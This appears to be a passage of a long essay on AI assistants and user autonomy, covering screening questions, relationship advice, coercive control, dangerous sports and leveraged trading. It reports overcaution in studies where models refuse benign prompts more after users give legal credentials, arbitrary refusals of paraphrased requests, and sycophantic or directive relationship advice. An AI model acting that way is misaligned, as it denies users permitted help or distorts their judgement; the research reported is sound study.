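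Asking the user can reduce the uncertainty, but it works much better when the user has left something out than when the user is lying. Suppose 1,000 people say they have locked themselves out, and 20 of them are lying. If the assistant asks whether the house is theirs, all 1,000 will probably say yes, so p is still 0.98. The 980 honest people have to wait longer for help, and the other 20 learn what answer the assistant is looking for.

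OpenAI (2025) ruled out such screening questions in the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec. If a user's intent is unclear and no other rule forbids the help, the model should usually assume good intentions and comply. It should "never ask the user to clarify their intent" in order to decide whether to refuse. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre. The model should calculate the volume and add a short note that explosives are dangerous. Asking whether the user means to build the bomb counts as a violation. If the user says they are building one and need to buy enough explosives, the model should refuse to do the same calculation.

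The example is easy because the formula for a sphere is in school textbooks and H is close to zero. The ban still makes sense in harder cases, since people with bad intentions rarely admit them. But it means the assistant can only help or refuse, even when a truthful user might have settled the doubt by adding more information.

The ban does not cover questions the assistant needs to ask to do the job well, which OpenAI encourages elsewhere in the same edition. For example, the assistant can ask the climber whether anyone is going with her, because the kit list depends on the answer. If she replies that she is taking her fourteen-year-old nephew, the assistant also learns that the trip puts someone else at risk. An ordinary question is enough here because she has no reason to hide him.

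Even useful questions take time, and they can require a user to disclose family matters she would rather keep private. OpenAI also warns that asking for confirmation too often may train users to approve everything automatically, which would make their answers nearly useless.

The October 2026 edition gives questions a larger role. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German summary of the new text, reports that when something is unclear, sensitive or expensive, the model should state its assumption or ask rather than decide silently. For example, an agent that pays a user's bills automatically should check with her if a payee's bank details have changed. That question is about what she wants, not whether she deserves help, so it is compatible with the 2025 ban. KIberblick does not report whether OpenAI kept the ban. Mowshowitz considers the two editions similar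 in philosophy and practice, which makes a reversal less likely but still possible.

### Answers that are safe either way

An assistant can also give whatever help would be harmless even if the description were false. It can tell the man outside his house to call a locksmith, who can ask for proof that he lives there, and it can refer the owner of the gun safe to the manufacturer. Suppose this gives a truthful user half the benefit of full help and a liar none.

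| Response | Expected result, house door | Expected result, gun safe |
|---|---|---|
| Full help | 0.58 | −1.02 |
| Answer that is safe either way | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 |

The cautious answer is the best choice for the gun safe and much better than a refusal. For the door, full help is slightly better, because 98 of every hundred people asking are honest and the cautious answer leaves them paying for a locksmith.

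OpenAI used this approach in 2025 for a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. The approved reply lists common methods without explaining in detail how to carry them out. OpenAI admits that a thief could use such tips, but treats this as misuse by a person rather than a fault in the model.

In another of OpenAI's examples, a 41-year-old father says he is thinking of voting for a certain candidate and asks the model to change his mind. If his description is true, this is clearly his own business, since he is asking to be persuaded. But OpenAI forbids political persuasion aimed at a particular person, and a user could get around that rule by "pretending to be the person they want to manipulate". The approved reply therefore gives general arguments for the other side that aren't tailored to him. This is slightly less useful to him if he is telling the truth, but it avoids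 giving a tailored script to someone who is impersonating a neighbour in order to manipulate them.

Users can easily miss what this method leaves out, so the assistant should tell them, as it would if a route were missing from the climber's plan. The method also suits requests for information better than requests for action, because an assistant can give a partial answer, such as a general description of how to open locks, but can't partially carry out an action like sending an email.

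### Earlier conversations

Memory of earlier conversations can fill some gaps without troubling the user. If the climber asked last month for help choosing a nursery for her son, the assistant has reason to think she has a child and can ask who will look after him during the climb.

It may also be wrong, since she might have been asking for her sister, or somebody else may have used her account. KIberblick reports that OpenAI now wants its models to weigh the usefulness of remembered information against the risk that it is out of date, misread or unsuitable for the audience. A model should distinguish what a user said from what it has inferred, and should not treat a one-off request as a lasting preference. An inferred preference may not override the user's explicit instruction.

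Guesses about motives are even less reliable. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines many observations of a person's behaviour into conclusions about why she acts as she does. Across 174 ratings on scales from −3 to 3, its conclusions scored much higher than an existing method's for depth (1.17 against −0.37) but somewhat lower for accuracy (1.30 against 1.72). In a second study, the system observed 12 people's computer use for at least four days and proposed actions on their behalf. Participants rated these actions as meeting their underlying needs significantly better than the alternatives did.

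Zhao and colleagues say the added depth did not reduce accuracy, and it may well help an agent that plans someone's week. It is much less useful to an assistant deciding whether to defer. The assistant needs information about who else the climb endangers, which a theory about why she wants to climb does not provide.

Memory also makes candour risky. If mentioning a child in March leads to a refusal in December, users will learn to say less, and the assistant will know less about the people its refusals are meant to protect. OpenAI's guidance, as KIberblick summarises it, is that users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalisation. A parent has good reason to wonder this if her assistant refuses to plan a climb because she once mentioned her child.

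### Users who explain who they are

In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More*, Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) found that three of the four small models they tested gave less help to users who explained themselves. The models had about eight billion parameters or fewer, so a law office could run them on its own computer to keep its files private.

The researchers took 200 prompts from each of five categories (violence, sexual content, harmful, unethical and illegal behaviour) in a collection of requests that sound harmful but are benign. They sent each prompt in English in four ways: on its own, after a claim to be a defence lawyer, after a claim to be legal counsel for a national supreme court, and after a "jailbreak", a text stating that the model's restrictions no longer applied.

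Both claims of authority clearly raised refusals in Llama 3.1, Gemma 4 and Apertus. Apertus, for example, refused 4 of the 200 sexual prompts when they were sent alone and 34 when they seemed to come from a lawyer. In Gemma and Apertus, a polite claim of authority caused more refusals than the jailbreak did. Qwen 3 refused only 21 of the 1,000 plain prompts, and its refusal rate barely changed.

The researchers repeated the test in French and German with the supreme court claim. Adding up the five categories gives these totals.

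| Refusals per 1,000 prompts | French, no claim | French, with claim | German, no claim | German, with claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 165 | 461 | 160 | 521 |
| Gemma 4 | 62 | 125 | 40 | 74 |
| Apertus | 14 | 250 | 19 | 31 |
| Qwen 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

An unverifiable claim is sometimes a reason for more suspicion. Suppose all 20 liars in the earlier example say they own the house, but only half of the 980 truthful people mention owning it. Among those who claim ownership, p falls from 98% to about 96%, which is still high enough to justify helping with the door.

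But suspicion cannot explain the refusals that Kucherenko and colleagues observed, because the prompts were benign whoever sent them. With H close to zero, helping would be the better choice even if p were very low. The team suggests that such prompts already resemble what safety training teaches a model to refuse, and that adding the claim is enough to trigger a refusal. The larger models behind Claude and ChatGPT may behave differently, but Kucherenko and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Campbell and colleagues in which telling a model that cybersecurity work was authorised also made it refuse more often.

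### The same request in other words

A user's choice of words can also affect whether she gets help. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, measured how consistently models treat harmless requests that mean nearly the same thing. They took 2,000 prompts from three existing collections, generated five paraphrases of each, and filtered the results for similar meaning, different wording and low risk. They then tested nine models on the remaining prompts, a little over 10,000 in total.

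For every prompt that a model refused, they found the five most similar prompts it had accepted. They then scored how differently the model processed the refused prompt and the accepted ones, using its representation of the words, its next-word predictions and its overall uncertainty. Their "confusion rate" is the share of refused prompts that scored at least 0.75.

| Model | Prompts refused | Confusion rate among refusals |
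|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% | 50.1% |
| o3 | 8.2% | 29.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7% | 40.9% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.7% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.8% | 6.1% |

Mistral 7B refused 499 prompts and Qwen 3 refused 500, but their confusion rates differed a hundredfold. A company that counted only refusals would have thought the two models equally good.

The confusion rate depends on a threshold that the researchers chose, and it is not the share of requests on which a model changed its answer. Their filter for similar meaning also let through some pairs that a reader would consider different requests. Anonto and colleagues tested models that companies have since replaced. Still, their results show that a low refusal rate can hide refusals that seem arbitrary to the person who receives them.

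For a deference rule, arbitrary refusals are a problem even when they are rare. A climber who asks about "surviving a night out alone" and one who asks about "planning a solo bivouac" want the same help with the same decision. A company can check for arbitrary refusals by sending its assistant many versions of one self-regarding request, some blunt, some clumsy and some from users who explain who they are, and looking for refusals that aren't justified by a difference in risk to other people.

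## Advice on intimate relationships

Suppose a woman asks an assistant to help her leave her partner of six years. She wants to work out what to say to him and which flats she could afford alone. He still loves her, has done nothing terrible and will probably be miserable for months. The assistant has only her description of him, but that hardly matters for this request, because the decision would be hers even if he were a much better partner than she says.

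### Nobody has a right to another person's love

If she leaves, her partner loses something he values. If every direct loss to someone else took a decision out of her domain, he would have a say in whether she left. But his interest in keeping the relationship is an interest in how she uses her body, time and affection, and a relationship needs both people to keep choosing it. The Kantian test gives the clearer answer, because her love never belonged to him, just as John's customers never belonged to John.

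A marriage vow complicates matters because a promise can give one spouse a claim on the other. The Prussian philosopher Wilhelm von Humboldt thought either spouse should be able to end a marriage just by declaring the wish to. Mill found this too simple, because he thought a person who encourages someone else to build a life around a promise owes them something, and that children add more duties. But he would not require a spouse to keep the promise "at all costs to the happiness of the reluctant party".

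Kant wrote in the *Doctrine of Right* that a spouse may bring back a partner who has left, as an owner may retrieve a thing. A Kantian today has good reason to reject this claim, because it gives one adult control over another's body. The marriage promise can still support claims to money or a fair division of the home.

### The partner's phone and the children

The woman's authority over whether she stays doesn't extend to her partner's belongings or private information. If she suspects an affair and wants help opening his messages or tracking his phone, the assistant should decline, though it can help her ask him directly. She needs no proof to leave him, so she can decide without the search. She may still copy any threatening messages he sent to her.

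Children have claims of their own, and so does their other parent. In England and Wales, a parent generally needs the agreement of everyone with parental responsibility, or a court's permission, to take a child abroad. The assistant can help her look for a flat near the school and draft a proposal for when each parent has the children, but it should not plan a secret move abroad. If she says he has hurt her or the children, asking for his agreement may be dangerous. The assistant should then direct her to a refuge or a family lawyer straight away, because a court can make an urgent order before he hears of it.

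### When she asks whether to leave

Many people ask an assistant for advice before they have decided what to do. OpenAI described its approach to such cases as "guiding—not deciding" in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). It published the statement after withdrawing an update that had made ChatGPT too agreeable. OpenAI said that if a user asks "Should I break up with my boyfriend?", ChatGPT should not give an answer, but should ask questions and help the user weigh the pros and cons.

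But giving her an opinion doesn't make the decision for her, and withholding one for her own good is open to Groll's objection. The same objection applies to HumanAgencyBench, which penalises models for recommending an option. The assistant does have a better reason for reticence about the boyfriend than about the cancer patient's operation, because it has only one person's account of him, whereas the patient's choice depended partly on published survival rates. It can say so and still give a conditional view, for example that if he has broken the same promise about gambling three times, she has little reason to trust a fourth. A woman who has already decided to leave isn't asking whether she should, so the assistant should help her with what to say.

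### Flattering advice

An assistant can also influence her decision by agreeing with her too readily, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that every one of these writers was in the wrong, but the models approved of what the writer had done in 51% of cases on average.

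The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute like those on the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a real dispute from their own past with a model that the researchers had set up either to flatter them or not. The percentages compare people who received flattering replies with those who received critical ones.

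| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, reply presented as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Own dispute, live chat of eight turns | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Neither the tone nor the supposed author significantly affected these two results. When participants wrote a message to the other person, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattery. Yet people rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher for quality.

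The experiments had no neutral group, so part of each gap may come from criticism lowering people's confidence. Cheng and colleagues left that group out after finding that people often read neutral replies as approval. This finding complicates OpenAI's approach, because an assistant that helps a woman list pros and cons without questioning her account of the quarrel may leave her believing it agrees with her.

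The flattering replies also mentioned the other person less often. An assistant can easily correct for this by asking a user how her partner would describe their quarrel. Asking doesn't infringe her authority, which covers what she does about the relationship but not the facts of the quarrel. She is entitled to leave him over a quarrel that was entirely her fault, and the assistant can help her leave without telling her she was right.

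### Real conversations about partners

In January 2026 Anthropic published *Who's in Charge?*, a study of how its users might lose control of their own decisions. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude models to classify 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from a week in December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions conflict with her values. Someone's real values are rarely clear from a transcript, so they mostly measured the potential for each kind of disempowerment.

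About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) could seriously distort a user's beliefs, and the other two kinds of severe case were rarer. When the researchers included moderate cases, relationships and lifestyle had the highest rate of any subject, at about 8%, compared with less than 1% for software development.

In one group of conversations about romantic relationships, Claude called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users "you must leave", and users accepted its verdicts without reasoning independently. In another, it wrote users' romantic messages across 50 or more exchanges, specifying the emojis and how many hours to wait before replying. The researchers report that some users later regretted sending such messages, using phrases such as "it wasn't me". They found signs that the user had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations. This is probably an underestimate,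 since few people return to the same conversation to complain.

The team also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Users approved of conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more often than average. Approval was well below average when the transcript showed that a user regretted her actions, but above average when a user had adopted a false belief, presumably because she did not know it was false. A company that trains its assistant on such ratings may therefore reward harmful advice, especially when users don't notice the harm.

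These figures do not measure violations of sovereignty. A user who asks for a break-up message and sends it unchanged has still made the final decision. In Enoch's terms, she may have lost non-alienation, because the message doesn't sound like her or express what she cares about. Sharma and colleagues themselves say that deferring to someone is not always disempowering. An assistant can reduce the risk by asking what she most wants her partner to understand before it drafts anything, and then writing the message if she still wants one.

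Users can also push an assistant into agreement. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers about 38,000 conversations from March and April of that year in which people asked for advice about their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships. Common faults were agreeing that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account, and helping users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness. Across all subjects, Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations when the user challenged it and 9% when the user did not, and users challenged it most often in conversations about relationships.

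Anthropic wrote training examples based on these patterns, and its next model, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic in relationship advice half as often as Opus 4.6. The company cannot say how much of the drop came from the new examples, since other things changed between the two models.

Whether the assistant should defer depends on what the user is challenging. It should defer if she says "it's my decision", but it should keep its earlier assessment if she says for the third time that her partner is "definitely gaslighting" her, because repeating the claim adds no evidence about him.

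### Coercive control

Sometimes the partner has shaped the decision the user reports. In England and Wales, section 76 of the *Serious Crime Act 2015* makes controlling or coercive behaviour towards a partner, former partner or relative a crime, with up to five years in prison. The offence applies if the behaviour is repeated or continuous, it has a serious effect on the victim, and the offender knows or ought to know that it will. An effect is serious if the victim fears violence on at least two occasions, or suffers alarm or distress that substantially disrupts their daily life.

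The section doesn't define "controlling" or "coercive", but Community Care Inform, a service for social workers, gives the government's definitions. Controlling behaviour is a range of acts designed to make someone subordinate or dependent by isolating them from support, exploiting their resources, regulating their everyday behaviour and depriving them of the means to be independent and escape. Coercive behaviour is a pattern of assault, threats, humiliation or other abuse used to harm, punish or frighten the victim.

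Ordinary couples also make decisions for each other. In *Controlling or Coercive Behaviour in an Intimate or Family Relationship*, the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) uses police guidance to help prosecutors distinguish this from abuse. In an abusive relationship, one partner's decisions can become rules, and breaking them has consequences for the other. A man who dislikes his wife's sister may grumble before every visit, but his dislike becomes a rule if his wife has to ask permission to go and he punishes her for going without it.

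A woman in this position may say firmly that she has chosen her life. The CPS warns that a woman's apparent consent can be a way of coping with abuse, or of reducing the danger to herself and her children. The government's statutory guidance, *Controlling or coercive behaviour* (2023), adds that victims may not recognise the pattern of abuse while living in it. Others stay because they have no money or nowhere to live, or because they think leaving is more dangerous, and the physical risk does increase around separation.

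A statement of choice is weak evidence when free and controlled people are almost equally likely to make it. Suppose that half of the users who describe such a partner are under his control. If 90% of the free users and 80% of the controlled users would say "this is my choice", then hearing it lowers the chance that a user is controlled from 50% to about 47%. The assistant would learn much more from her answer to "what happens if you see your sister anyway?"

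What she has said does not weaken her claim to decide either. Fear can make her choice less voluntary without making her incompetent, and she may know better than anyone which evenings are dangerous. In Wright's example, a gunman orders a man to dance, and a bystander who stops the man from dancing may get him shot. The threat is a reason to act against the gunman or help the victim get away, but it does not give anyone else the right to direct the victim.

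### Naming the pattern

Suppose a woman's partner keeps her wages, checks her phone and expects her to ask before seeing her sister. She visited her sister without asking, and now she wants the assistant to write him an apology. She says she is happy and likes having someone take charge.

The assistant could first ask whether anyone else uses her phone, since a partner who checks it may read the conversation. West Northamptonshire Council's *Coercive or controlling behaviour* has a quick exit button for readers with the same worry. If she says the conversation is private, the assistant could tell her that domestic abuse services call the pattern she describes coercive control. It could add that it has heard only her side, and that a helpline would talk to her without requiring her to leave. Then it would write the apology if she still wanted it.

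If her partner is overbearing but she is free to ignore him, she reads a few unwelcome sentences and still gets her message. If he controls her, she gains a term to look up and somebody to call, and the apology may keep the evening calm. If the assistant refused to write it, to avoid going along with the abuse, she would go home without the one thing she thought would help. If her account is unfair to him, the assistant has described what she reported without calling him an abuser.

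The response works less well if he reads her messages, because a helpline number in her chat history could provoke him. The assistant should then write the apology and save the explanation until she is using a safer device. This may leave a woman in danger without information she badly needs. But if she says he is threatening her now, the assistant should give her the emergency number at once.

Xu and colleagues count signs of coercion among the cues for what they call an autonomy situation, in which someone's decisions are under pressure or at risk of passing to the chatbot. This woman already lives with someone who tells her what to do. An assistant that tries to relieve that pressure by telling her she must leave risks making the decision for her.

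### When the user is the controlling partner

The partner may also use an assistant, and he might ask it to put a hidden location tracker on her phone because the area is unsafe at night and he worries about her. The CPS lists spyware and monitoring among controlling acts, and notes that a person exerting control may claim to be acting in the victim's best interests. English law gives him a defence if he believed he was doing so and his behaviour was reasonable in all the circumstances, but not if he made her fear violence.

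Under the sovereignty positions, a husband who tracks his wife for her safety is still acting paternalistically, because where she goes is hers to decide. He might say that she agreed to it, but the assistant has only his word for that, and her agreement might itself be a way of coping. Instead of helping him track her, the assistant can explain how two people can share their locations openly from their own phones, and how either of them can turn it off. This is much more useful to a worried husband than to a controlling one.

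Other requests are less obvious. He may ask for help writing a message asking when she will be home, or for a budget that puts both salaries into his account. Each is innocent in many marriages, and only a series of them over several months would suggest control. An assistant that remembers such a series has specific evidence and should stop helping with the parts that restrict her. It can also tell him that services exist for people worried about how they treat a partner.

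He may sincerely believe that he is the one being wronged. If he says that she lies about where she goes and makes him look foolish, a sycophantic assistant will agree with him, and judging by Cheng's experiments, he will probably become surer of himself and less willing to apologise. The disempowerment study provides little evidence about users like him, because its first filter removed conversations in which the user showed malicious intent.

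### If she insists on staying

Suppose the woman understands what the assistant has told her about coercive control and says that she is staying.

Feinberg would ask whether she is staying with her partner freely, and he would require better evidence than usual because the possible harm is grave. If she stays out of love, has her own money and does not fear her partner, her decision is final. If she stays because he has threatened her, her choice is not voluntary enough for others to have to respect it. They may then intervene to remove the threat, but once it is gone, she still decides whether to stay.

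A Kantian would look first at the man's control of the woman's wages and phone. The government's phrase about depriving someone of the means for independence describes this wrong almost exactly as Ripstein might. The state may therefore act against him without claiming to know what is good for her. Kant accepted laws that let a husband direct his wife and required her to obey, but his argument against selling oneself into slavery means that no promise can give the man complete control over her. If she asks the assistant to do nothing, it must not use her email account to report him.

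People who weigh sovereignty against other interests can treat the danger itself as a reason to override her wishes, so they might support alerting the police. Prosecutors sometimes proceed without a victim's support, after considering her safety and that of any children. But they can investigate first and ask a court for an order to protect her. An assistant that alerts the police after one conversation can do neither, and the partner may retaliate against her before anyone arrives. Pope's conditions require strong evidence and a high chance of success, so they will usually rule out such a report unless her life is in immediate danger.

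Under all three positions, the case is different if there are children in the home, because they have not chosen to stay and the statutory guidance counts a child who sees, hears or experiences domestic abuse as a victim too. The assistant should tell her this plainly and offer to help her find support for the children.

If she has no children and still wants to stay, the assistant should not repeat its warning each time she asks about something unrelated. It can help her with what she does want, which may include seeing her sister more often or having her wages paid into an account in her own name.

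## Bodily choices, dangerous sport and speculative money

A user with no dependants who wants to parachute off a cliff, or bet her savings on the price of the euro, bears most of the risk herself. Her friends may worry and a rescue team may be called out, but on Feinberg's test the decision is usually still hers. An assistant still has to decide how much to tell her about the danger.

### Deaths per jump and per climb

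Skydiving is safer than many people assume. The United States Parachute Association's *How Safe is Skydiving?* reports 16 deaths in about 3.47 million American jumps in 2025. *The ground is the limit* (Damhuis, van der Wal and colleagues, 2024) found a higher death rate in the Netherlands over a longer, earlier period.

BASE jumpers leap from buildings, antennas, bridges and cliffs. Brodmann Maeder, Andenmatten and colleagues (2023), in *BASE Jumping in the Lauterbrunnen Valley*, counted 39 deaths over ten years at this famous Swiss site. Nobody had recorded how many jumps took place there, so they relied on a local estimate of between 5,000 and 20,000 a year. *Mountaineers on Mount Everest* gives death rates among first-time climbers who went above base camp.

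| Activity | Deaths | Jumps or climbers | Risk of death each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skydiving, United States, 2025 | 16 | 3.47 million jumps | 1 in 217,000 |
| Skydiving, Netherlands, 1995–2020 | 26 | 2.1 million jumps | 1 in 81,000 |
| BASE jumping, Lauterbrunnen, 2007–2016 | 39 | 50,000 to 200,000 jumps | Between 1 in 5,100 and 1 in 1,300 |
| Climbing Everest, 2015–2019 | 10 | 1,181 climbers | 1 in 118 |

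The last column can mislead because a jump takes minutes and an Everest expedition takes weeks. One attempt on Everest is about as dangerous as 11 to 43 BASE jumps, and a keen jumper may make that many in a season. If the risk stays the same each time, someone who makes a hundred BASE jumps has a 2% to 7.5% chance of dying. If an assistant quotes the risk of one jump to a woman planning a summer of them, the figure is accurate but understates the risk she is considering.

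Experience protects people less than they may hope. On Everest, climbers' death rate did not depend on their experience. USPA reports that many skydiving accidents happen when experienced jumpers misjudge a landing under a working parachute. If a user says twenty years in the Alps will keep her safe on Everest, she may be wrong about a fact, and the assistant should tell her before helping her plan.

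### Whether the size of the risk matters

An attempt on Everest is about 1,800 times as likely to kill someone as a skydive in the United States. For Ripstein and Feinberg, that difference does not affect who should decide, and *Feinberg's Anti-Paternalism and the Balancing Strategy* (2005) confirms this about Feinberg. Only people who weigh sovereignty against safety can count the difference in risk directly.

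The size of the risk does affect what an assistant should tell a user. A first-time skydiver learns little from a warning about a 1-in-217,000 chance of death. It may be more useful to tell her that 5.6% of the association's members needed medical treatment for a skydiving injury in 2025, most often to an ankle. But an assistant that plans an Everest expedition and leaves out the death rate has omitted one of the most important facts about the trip.

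A graver risk also justifies a more careful check that the user understands it. A paternalist could abuse this by always demanding more proof, so the assistant should decide in advance what the user needs to know. Once a BASE jumper can say roughly how often people die at the site and what usually kills them, the assistant has no further reason to question her.

In *A new anti-paternalist theory*, Leonard (2008), then a student at Glasgow, describes a boxer named Paul. Doctors have warned Paul that blows to the head will cause him severe mental damage in old age. Leonard would let him box because Paul knows what he wants now, and nobody can be sure what he will want later.

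Leonard adds that a ban would benefit nobody, because if Paul never boxed, the damaged old man who regretted boxing would never exist. This is unconvincing. A man who reaches seventy with his memory intact has benefited from the ban, even if he has nothing to regret. The better argument for letting Paul box is that he is risking his own old age. To make an informed choice, he therefore has to think about what his life at seventy might be like, as well as about the next fight.

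### Stating a risk once

A useful warning is specific. A BASE jumper already knows that her sport is extremely dangerous, so she learns much more from details. If she asks which launch points suit her experience, an assistant could tell her that between one in 5,100 and one in 1,300 jumps at Lauterbrunnen ended in death. It could add that people in wingsuits can fly at over 250 kilometres an hour and are unlikely to survive hitting anything at that speed. It should then answer her question.

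OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec includes some guidance on when to speak up, using examples where the model is watching live video. If a user walks away from a lit stove, the model should say nothing. If black smoke later rises from the pan, the model should tell them. If a user is working under scaffolding that looks ready to fall, the model should briefly say so and ask them to be careful.

The same approach works in a written conversation. After one clear warning, the assistant should raise the danger again only if something has changed or the user shows that she misunderstood. She needs new information if she switches from an ordinary parachute jump to a wingsuit flight, but not if she asks what to pack. A plan can also include a wind speed above which she should not jump, a limit she can use on the day without feeling lectured.

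Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's position in the October 2026 edition more bluntly, saying that the model should warn a person who is being an idiot but "let them be an idiot". This is close to Mill's view of the unsafe bridge.

### The first-time chainsaw user

In another of OpenAI's 2025 examples, a user on a video call points at a chainsaw and asks how to use it. In the approved reply, the assistant assumes the user is new to chainsaws and recommends professional guidance. OpenAI marks "Just pick it up and start cutting!" as a violation.

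In the next example, someone is chopping vegetables with a loose grip, and the model should point out the grip and suggest a video on knife handling. OpenAI rejects a reply that only recommends professional guidance, saying it "refuses to be helpful", although it approves the same sentence, word for word, in the chainsaw example.

The difference in risk explains some of this. OpenAI asks the model to consider how dangerous the activity is and how much skill the user needs to make it safer, and a bad tip about a chainsaw could lead to someone losing a leg. This caution is not necessarily paternalistic, because the concern is that the assistant may misjudge the saw or the user's stance over a video link. But the approved reply teaches the user nothing, and they may well start the saw anyway. The assistant would do better to explain how a saw can kick back towards the user, list the protective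 clothing, and urge them to have someone experienced beside them for the first cut. It should also tell them which parts it is leaving out because they can't be taught safely by video.

These examples describe how OpenAI wants its models to behave. OpenAI says in the same document that the models in its products do not yet fully reflect it.

### Refusing treatment, fasting and cosmetic surgery

English law gives a competent adult the final say over whether doctors treat her. In a 2002 case, a woman known as Ms B, who was paralysed from the neck down, had asked her doctors to switch off the ventilator that kept her alive. They refused and offered to wean her off it gradually, which she did not want. The judge, Dame Elizabeth Butler-Sloss, found that Ms B was competent and that the hospital had been treating her unlawfully. She awarded £100 in nominal damages, which recognise a wrong without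 compensating for a loss. Ms B then moved to another hospital, where doctors switched off the ventilator.

An assistant is more likely to hear from someone like a single man of seventy who wants to decline chemotherapy and needs help writing to his oncologist. He should know how much time the treatment might give him, what the cancer will probably do without it, and whether he could change his mind in a month. He should also know that he can still have treatment for pain if he refuses. If he has considered these points, the assistant should write a letter that states his decision clearly and doesn't invite the oncologist to talk him out of it.

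Fasting is harder to judge because the same request can come from a considered plan or from an illness. Someone planning a week-long religious fast may not know that the danger continues after the fast ends. British medical guidance treats people who have eaten little or nothing for more than five days as at risk when they resume eating. The assistant should tell the person this, ask about diabetes and any medicines they take, and suggest that a doctor supervise the fast.

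In OpenAI's example, by contrast, a user says she hates how fat she is and asks how to starve herself without others noticing. In the approved reply, the assistant declines and offers to look for other ways to get what she wants. Feinberg could accept this, because her self-disgust and secrecy are evidence that an eating disorder may be driving her choice, as anorexia drove E's refusal of food. The same reply would serve the woman planning a religious fast poorly, because she has shown no self-disgust or secrecy.

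Cosmetic surgery can be riskier than it looks. In 2017 a task force of plastic surgeons estimated that enlarging the buttocks with the patient's own fat might kill as many as one patient in 3,000, a risk within the range for a BASE jump at Lauterbrunnen. Surgeons have since changed how they inject the fat, and later estimates are much lower. A patient therefore needs to know which method her surgeon uses, as well as the operation's average risk. She does not need the assistant's opinion that she looks fine already, unless she asks for it. But if she has had four nose operations and hated every result, the assistant should mention body dysmorphic disorder, an obsessive concern with a supposed flaw in one's appearance. Surgery seldom relieves the disorder.

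### Removing a healthy limb

A few people want a surgeon to remove a healthy arm or leg. Many have felt since childhood that the limb does not belong to them. They know that it is healthy, and many reason well about everything else. In the late 1990s Robert Smith, a surgeon in Falkirk, Scotland, amputated a healthy leg from each of two men at their request. The hospital then stopped him from doing more of these operations.

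Feinberg holds that a person's consent is sufficient to permit what a willing surgeon does to her body, so he seems committed to allowing the operation if the choice is voluntary enough. Many people who agree with him about mountaineering find this hard to accept. *Liberalism and Paternalism* (2005) expresses a similar unease about his position in general. It was written by a philosopher whom Feinberg had once convinced but who had since become less sure, despite strong liberal instincts.

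Feinberg could avoid the conclusion by treating the wish itself as proof that the patient is incompetent, but then anyone could disqualify a choice by finding it strange enough. The wish is now a recognised disorder, called body integrity dysphoria, but a diagnosis does not settle whether a patient is competent, as the case of C and his gangrenous foot showed. Kant thought it wrong even to give away a tooth to be transplanted into someone else, yet his theory gives nobody else the right to prevent it.

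This case may be harder than people who weigh sovereignty against a person's good expect, because they have to explain why losing a leg harms someone who has wanted it for thirty years and expects to be happier afterwards. If her good depends on her own informed wishes, the operation may improve her life, and concern for her safety gives them little to weigh against her decision. If her good depends on an ideal of how a human life should go, they can call the amputation a grave loss, but the same ideal might also count against monastic fasting and boxing.

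Arneson faces this difficulty when he tries to justify banning some kinds of self-harm by arguing, without appealing to religion, that human life has a special value. *Comments on Richard Arneson's "Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism"* (2005) grants that his proposal fits our intuitions about imagined cases. But it objects that the proposal requires an "ideal-regarding" concept of a person's interests, which is a significant drawback, though perhaps one worth accepting.

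Refusing the operation can also do harm, because some people damage the limb themselves until a surgeon has to remove it. An assistant should talk about the wish without disgust, explain what clinicians know about the condition, and help the user find a specialist. Since the operation can't be undone, the assistant should look for strong evidence that she has considered living with the limb. It should not explain how to injure the limb at home, because it cannot examine her or stop the bleeding, and it has too little evidence that her choice is voluntary enough for something so permanent.

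### Trading with borrowed money

On both sovereignty views, a person's money is within her domain, so she may lose her savings on a foolish trade as long as the savings are hers alone and losing them breaks no duty to anyone.

She will probably lose some of them. In 2018 the European Securities and Markets Authority reported that between 74% and 89% of retail accounts typically lost money on contracts for difference, which are bets on the price of something the trader does not own. Practice seems to help very little. *Day Trading for a Living?* (2020), by Fernando Chague, Rodrigo De-Losso and Bruno Giovannetti, examined people who began day trading Brazilian stock futures. Of those who traded for more than 300 days, 97% lost money and only 1.1% earned more than the minimum wage.

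Most people trade to make money, and these figures show that most of them lose it. The Everest death rate is a different kind of warning, because a mountaineer gets to climb even though she might die. An assistant that quotes the loss rate is telling the trader that she probably won't get what she wants from trading. If she replies that she enjoys it and has set aside £500 a year for it, as other people do for football tickets, the loss rate is no longer a reason to stop.

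She also needs to understand leverage, which means trading with more money than she puts in. At 30 to 1, a stake of £1,000 controls a position worth £30,000, so a price fall of about 3.3% loses the whole stake. A user who knows that "leverage magnifies losses" may still not realise that an ordinary week in the market could lose her the whole stake. The assistant should do this calculation with her own figures.

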